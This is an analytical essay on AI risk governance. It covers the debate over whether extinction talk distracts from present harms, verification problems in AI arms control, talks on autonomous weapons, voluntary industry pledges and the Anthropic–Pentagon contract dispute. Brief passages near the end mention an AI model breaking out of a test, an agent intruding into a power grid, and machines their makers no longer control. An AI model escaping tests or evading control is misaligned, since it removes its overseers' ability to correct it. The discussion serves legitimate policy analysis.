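Writers who say that talk of human extinction from AI is a distraction rarely set out every step of their reasoning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument from interviews, blog posts and articles, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. According to the argument, when people talk about extinction, investors pour money into AI, technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves, their companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for systems that do not yet exist. The conclusion is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

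Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claim is true, whether talk of extinction is the cause, and whether the result would distract from other risks. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think the success of ChatGPT explains this growth better than fear of extinction does, and that it explains the fear too. Executives are prominent in the debate, but leaders of powerful industries usually are, and tobacco and energy companies gained influence while playing down the risks of their products.

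They point to legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophes from the largest models. One of his reasons was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as dangerous.

They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer's engineers could spend time removing biased and abusive text from training data, which might reduce present harm but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Time spent on one risk would then be taken from the other. But they conclude that the evidence for serious distraction is weak, since interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while fear of extinction spread. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, so critics may not consider the conclusion neutral.

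Almost all of this evidence concerns bias, fake content and jobs. California's bills on deepfakes don't show whether defence ministries examine their targeting software carefully enough. The replies therefore answer critics who worry about social harms better than they answer Khlaaf and colleagues, whose complaint is about military surveillance and targeting.

*Nature*'s editorial also argued that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race for them, which speeds up military AI. If so, the stories make narrow dangers worse, however much attention those dangers get. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people can warn about catastrophe without describing AI as something every country must have. This is true, but some people do both, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did when he urged the United States to race.

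Other replies question whether anyone has to choose between the two kinds of risk. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical response to the editorial, asks why people cannot care about both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh later did, that the harm present AI does to society and politics could worsen other threats to humanity. On that view, even someone who cared only about extinction would have a reason to work on narrow AI. These arguments are most useful for work that reduces both kinds of risk, such as securing power grids against hackers. They do not settle how a foundation should divide a limited budget between the two.

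A critic can also deny that catastrophe is likely, as El Louadi (2025) does in *Humanity in the Age of AI* when he disputes two well-known 2025 forecasts of it. This is separate from the argument that catastrophic risks distract from narrow ones, because whether a danger distracts people does not depend only on how likely it is.

Swoboda and colleagues examine another argument for spending little on superintelligence, which does not depend on the claim that it distracts people. On this view, AI is dangerous only when people are reckless, careless or malicious, and governments already have good reasons to restrain such people, which would also prevent catastrophes from superintelligence. For example, an army that learned to check its target lists properly might also be less likely to hand control to a more powerful system.

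Swoboda and colleagues agree that better human judgement would prevent many disasters, but doubt that it would be enough. To know which mistakes matter most, somebody has to study the catastrophes they could cause. Even if several research teams each behaved responsibly, others could combine their results into something dangerous. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they also warn that people might not get a chance to correct their mistakes with a superintelligent machine.

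## Whether the same rules can serve against both dangers

A government can partly avoid choosing between the dangers of narrow and general AI if one measure reduces both. In the made-up budget above, the money could prevent at most 1 point of expected harm. A measure that cut both risks by 6% would prevent about 1.2 points, and the government could adopt it without settling which danger was larger. But many such measures need agreement between rivals, who want to be able to check that the other side is keeping its word.

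### Why AI is hard to inspect

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. Inspectors have to be able to detect violations without learning much else. This is easy with warships because they look different from civilian ships. It is harder with nuclear power because a civilian programme can hide a military one. But nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy, so an International Atomic Energy Agency inspector who visits one learns little about the country's army.

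AI is hard to limit through arms control because its military and civilian forms look almost the same and it is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" of arms control.

Suppose countries A and B agree not to train AI to find each other's submarines. B suspects that one of A's data centres is breaking the agreement, but A says the centre is modelling ocean currents. The building and the chips would look the same either way. To find out, B's inspectors would have to read the code and the training data, which might reveal where A's underwater sensors are and how well they work. A would refuse even if it were honest, so B could not treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

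Fujimoto and Benz make a similar point with a missile treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, a physical test that any trained person could repeat. AI has no equivalent test, because researchers' methods for working out what goes on inside neural networks don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

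Fujimoto and Benz add that AI moves faster than negotiators and that private companies lead its development. They conclude that the time for AI arms control may not have come. They want AI researchers to take a leading part in inventing the missing tests. For now, they point to confidence-building measures as an alternative, in which states share information about what they are doing but don't have to give up weapons.

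The dead zone is a strong objection to rules about what software can do, but a weaker one to rules about things outsiders can see, such as how many armed boats patrol a strait or how much electricity a data centre uses.

### A cartel of governments and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making military AI look different from civilian AI. They point out that governments have done this before, though for other reasons. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, which made it possible to tell the two apart by satellite.

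A small group of leading states and companies, which Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI cartel", would agree on ways to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a digital mark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. Members would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to any country that ignored the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts exports of nuclear technology.

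Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Some retailers will sell only certified wood, so timber companies pay for certification. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to have similar influence over AI companies, because governments buy so much AI.

The marks would let each side see how much military AI the other had, but would not limit it by themselves. This visibility would make a cautious government less likely to assume the worst and make later limits easier to check. However, a state that wanted to cheat could leave the marks off, and its rivals would again be unable to tell its military software from a civilian product.

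Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel works only if cheating does not bring a large or lasting advantage and reaching general AI first does not allow one state to eliminate its rivals. It could work if James Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter a country with general AI. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a short lead could become a monopoly, every member has too much to gain by cheating. A plan for controlling narrow weapons therefore depends on how dangerous general AI turns out to be.

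### Rules for narrow systems

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the head of the Red Cross called for binding rules by 2026. They renewed the call in August. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they want to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people.

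Many states thought they were ready to negotiate. A group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, had been drafting possible elements of an agreement since 2024. Support for negotiating from that draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries backed a resolution on the subject at the UN (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador proposed 2028 as a compromise, with 15 days of negotiation each year.

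The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to formal negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to prevent them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The expert group will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding.

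The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had to formulate possible elements of an agreement, and now it has to draft the agreement itself. But the governments that blocked a treaty mandate this year can do so again in 2028.

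Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention. Other governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties reduced the use of both weapons, but fear of Russia has since led Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states to withdraw from the landmine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out the largest armies would face the same pressure, and it would not cover a clash between American and Chinese drones.

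Even a binding treaty might miss much of the danger. It would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, in which a person approves the targets. A ban on weapons that target people would also permit two fleets of armed boats to fire on each other automatically, the case most likely to start a war by accident.

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later it adopted one on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it. Neither resolution is legally binding.

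The summits on responsible military AI have also lost support from the largest powers. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present did so, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants limits but fears being the only one to accept them.

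The most important pledge on AI between the United States and China is a single sentence from November 2024, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It provides for no inspections, and it does not cover software that advises those humans or tells them an attack is coming. But it requires neither side to give up anything it wants to keep, which helps to explain why two rivals could agree on it.

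The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's targeting program therefore does not have to meet the strict requirements that apply to a program a hospital uses to choose patients. Since August 2026, the act has required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It also requires companies that make image, voice or video generators to mark the output so that other software can detect it, with extra time for older products.

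These labelling duties help honest broadcasters more than they hinder forgers. They don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and many of the accounts that spread fakes during the fighting between India and Pakistan may have belonged to such people. A foreign intelligence agency will not label its forgeries. If most legitimate AI-generated content is marked, viewers may trust an unmarked fake more.

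### Pledges about advanced AI

Governments have taken up advanced AI more recently, and mostly through voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the title does not limit the accord to machines far more capable than people. According to Reuters, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

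The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

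Al Jazeera reported that Guterres asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. That deadline would fall a year before the experts on autonomous weapons finish their draft. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of software task that AI can complete will double about seven times before the end of 2028. Rules that name particular abilities may be out of date by then, so negotiators would do better to regulate what people do with a system, such as letting it fire without approval.

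None of these pledges addresses how armies use the models. The accord covers companies that sell to the Pentagon, but its deadlines concern only the companies' own safety teams and auditors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit military use of its AI through its contract with the Pentagon. It signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, when its model Claude was already part of Maven. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

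American law leaves room for both autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. American agencies can also legally buy much personal data, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that today's models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision.

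The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. The second point is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army cannot easily make plans that depend on software whose maker may object during a war.

In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. This suggests Anthropic and the government were arguing partly about who would enforce the limits.

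Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic says it is considering further review.

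The dispute counts against one part of the cartel proposal. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to accept restrictions because governments, as large customers, will demand them. In this case the government used its buying power to get rid of a restriction. A future government that wanted limits could still use that power to demand them, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its contracts would be slow to propose them first.

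Anthropic's terms were also narrow. They would have allowed Claude to draw up a list of targets for officers to approve, like the list that may have included the school in Minab.

### Measures that reduce both dangers

Reporting accidents is useful whatever kind of AI caused them, because others can then check their own systems for the same problem. An army might report that its software mistakes flares for gunfire, or a laboratory that its model broke out of a test. The EU already requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories of the Paris Call have promised to share alerts, but armed forces have made no comparable promise.

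Rivals could start with accidents that both can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, and their navies reviewed incidents every year. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. It would cover how the machines behave near each other, so inspectors would not need to read any code, which avoids the dead zone. The same rules would apply unchanged if general AI were steering the vehicles.

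Outside testing also avoids the dead zone if each country tests its own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute learned what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a network without having to show Russia the results. Independent testers inside a defence ministry could examine targeting software in the same way. Such tests do little to reassure a rival, who has no reason to believe the results, but they make accidents less likely. The White House Accord moves companies towards outside auditing, while the Pentagon has cut its own independent testing staff.

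Hotlines are cheap, and the one between the Indian and Pakistani armies helped to end the fighting in May 2025. They could matter as much for general AI. If one country's AI agent accidentally breaks into another's power grid, the first country's best chance of preventing retaliation is to call the second before it discovers the intrusion. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

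Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a country can act alone to make its AI industry more resilient and to get better at tracing hidden attacks to whoever carried them out. Neither measure threatens anyone else, and tracing helps against ordinary hackers too. Human control of nuclear launch, which Biden and Xi endorsed, also guards against both a faulty warning program and a much more capable machine that its makers no longer control.

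### Measures that help against only one

Other measures work against one danger but do little about the other. Labels on synthetic media, limits on police face recognition and a requirement for soldiers to be present on the battlefield all deal with narrow AI, but they would do nothing about a laboratory whose AI was rapidly improving itself.

Rules based on computing power, by contrast, are better suited to general AI than to narrow AI. Governments can find the few data centres large enough to train the most advanced models, so these rules are easier to enforce than most. But a swarming drone can run on a module far below the export-control threshold, and a face-recognition program needs little more. A government that adopted only these rules could delay general AI without removing any weapon now in use.

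Ranking the dangers still matters because diplomats have limited time and rivals will make only so many concessions. If China would accept either a limit on autonomous boats near Taiwan or inspections of large data centres, but not both, the United States would have to decide which it wanted more.

### Measures that work against each other

Trying to win the race to general AI makes it harder to negotiate limits on military AI. Suppose country A proposes a ban on software that tracks submarines while it spends heavily to reach general AI first. Country B's officials expect general AI to be able to write that software in days, so they think A would be giving up very little. They may see the proposal as an attempt to hold B back until A has general AI, and refuse.

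Mueller warns that when a country's actions and words differ, its rivals believe the actions. He adds that restraint would not quickly repair a bad reputation, so a government that slowed down could not count on a quick agreement in return. This weakens the case for slowing down unilaterally, but it also gives a government that plans to negotiate later a reason to start building trust now.

Openness causes a similar problem. Sarah Kreps wants developers to reveal enough for rivals to follow their progress, but Mueller notes that sharing technology also makes rivals better able to attack. Test results and computing power totals reveal less than code or model weights, so governments could publish the results and totals while protecting the code and weights.

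Armies that buy general-purpose models from commercial companies also undo the separation between military and civilian AI that Vaynman and Volpe want. If the same model answers students' questions and ranks missile batteries, no special chip or separate design marks it as military, and a rival has more reason to treat the company's civilian data centres as targets.

Protecting those data centres also conflicts with the proposal to deter rival superintelligence projects by sabotage. Stronger defences keep out thieves and terrorists, but the proposal works only if every major power's data centres stay vulnerable. Mueller says a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. The United States would have to choose, and its companies, which own most of the buildings, have little reason to leave them exposed.
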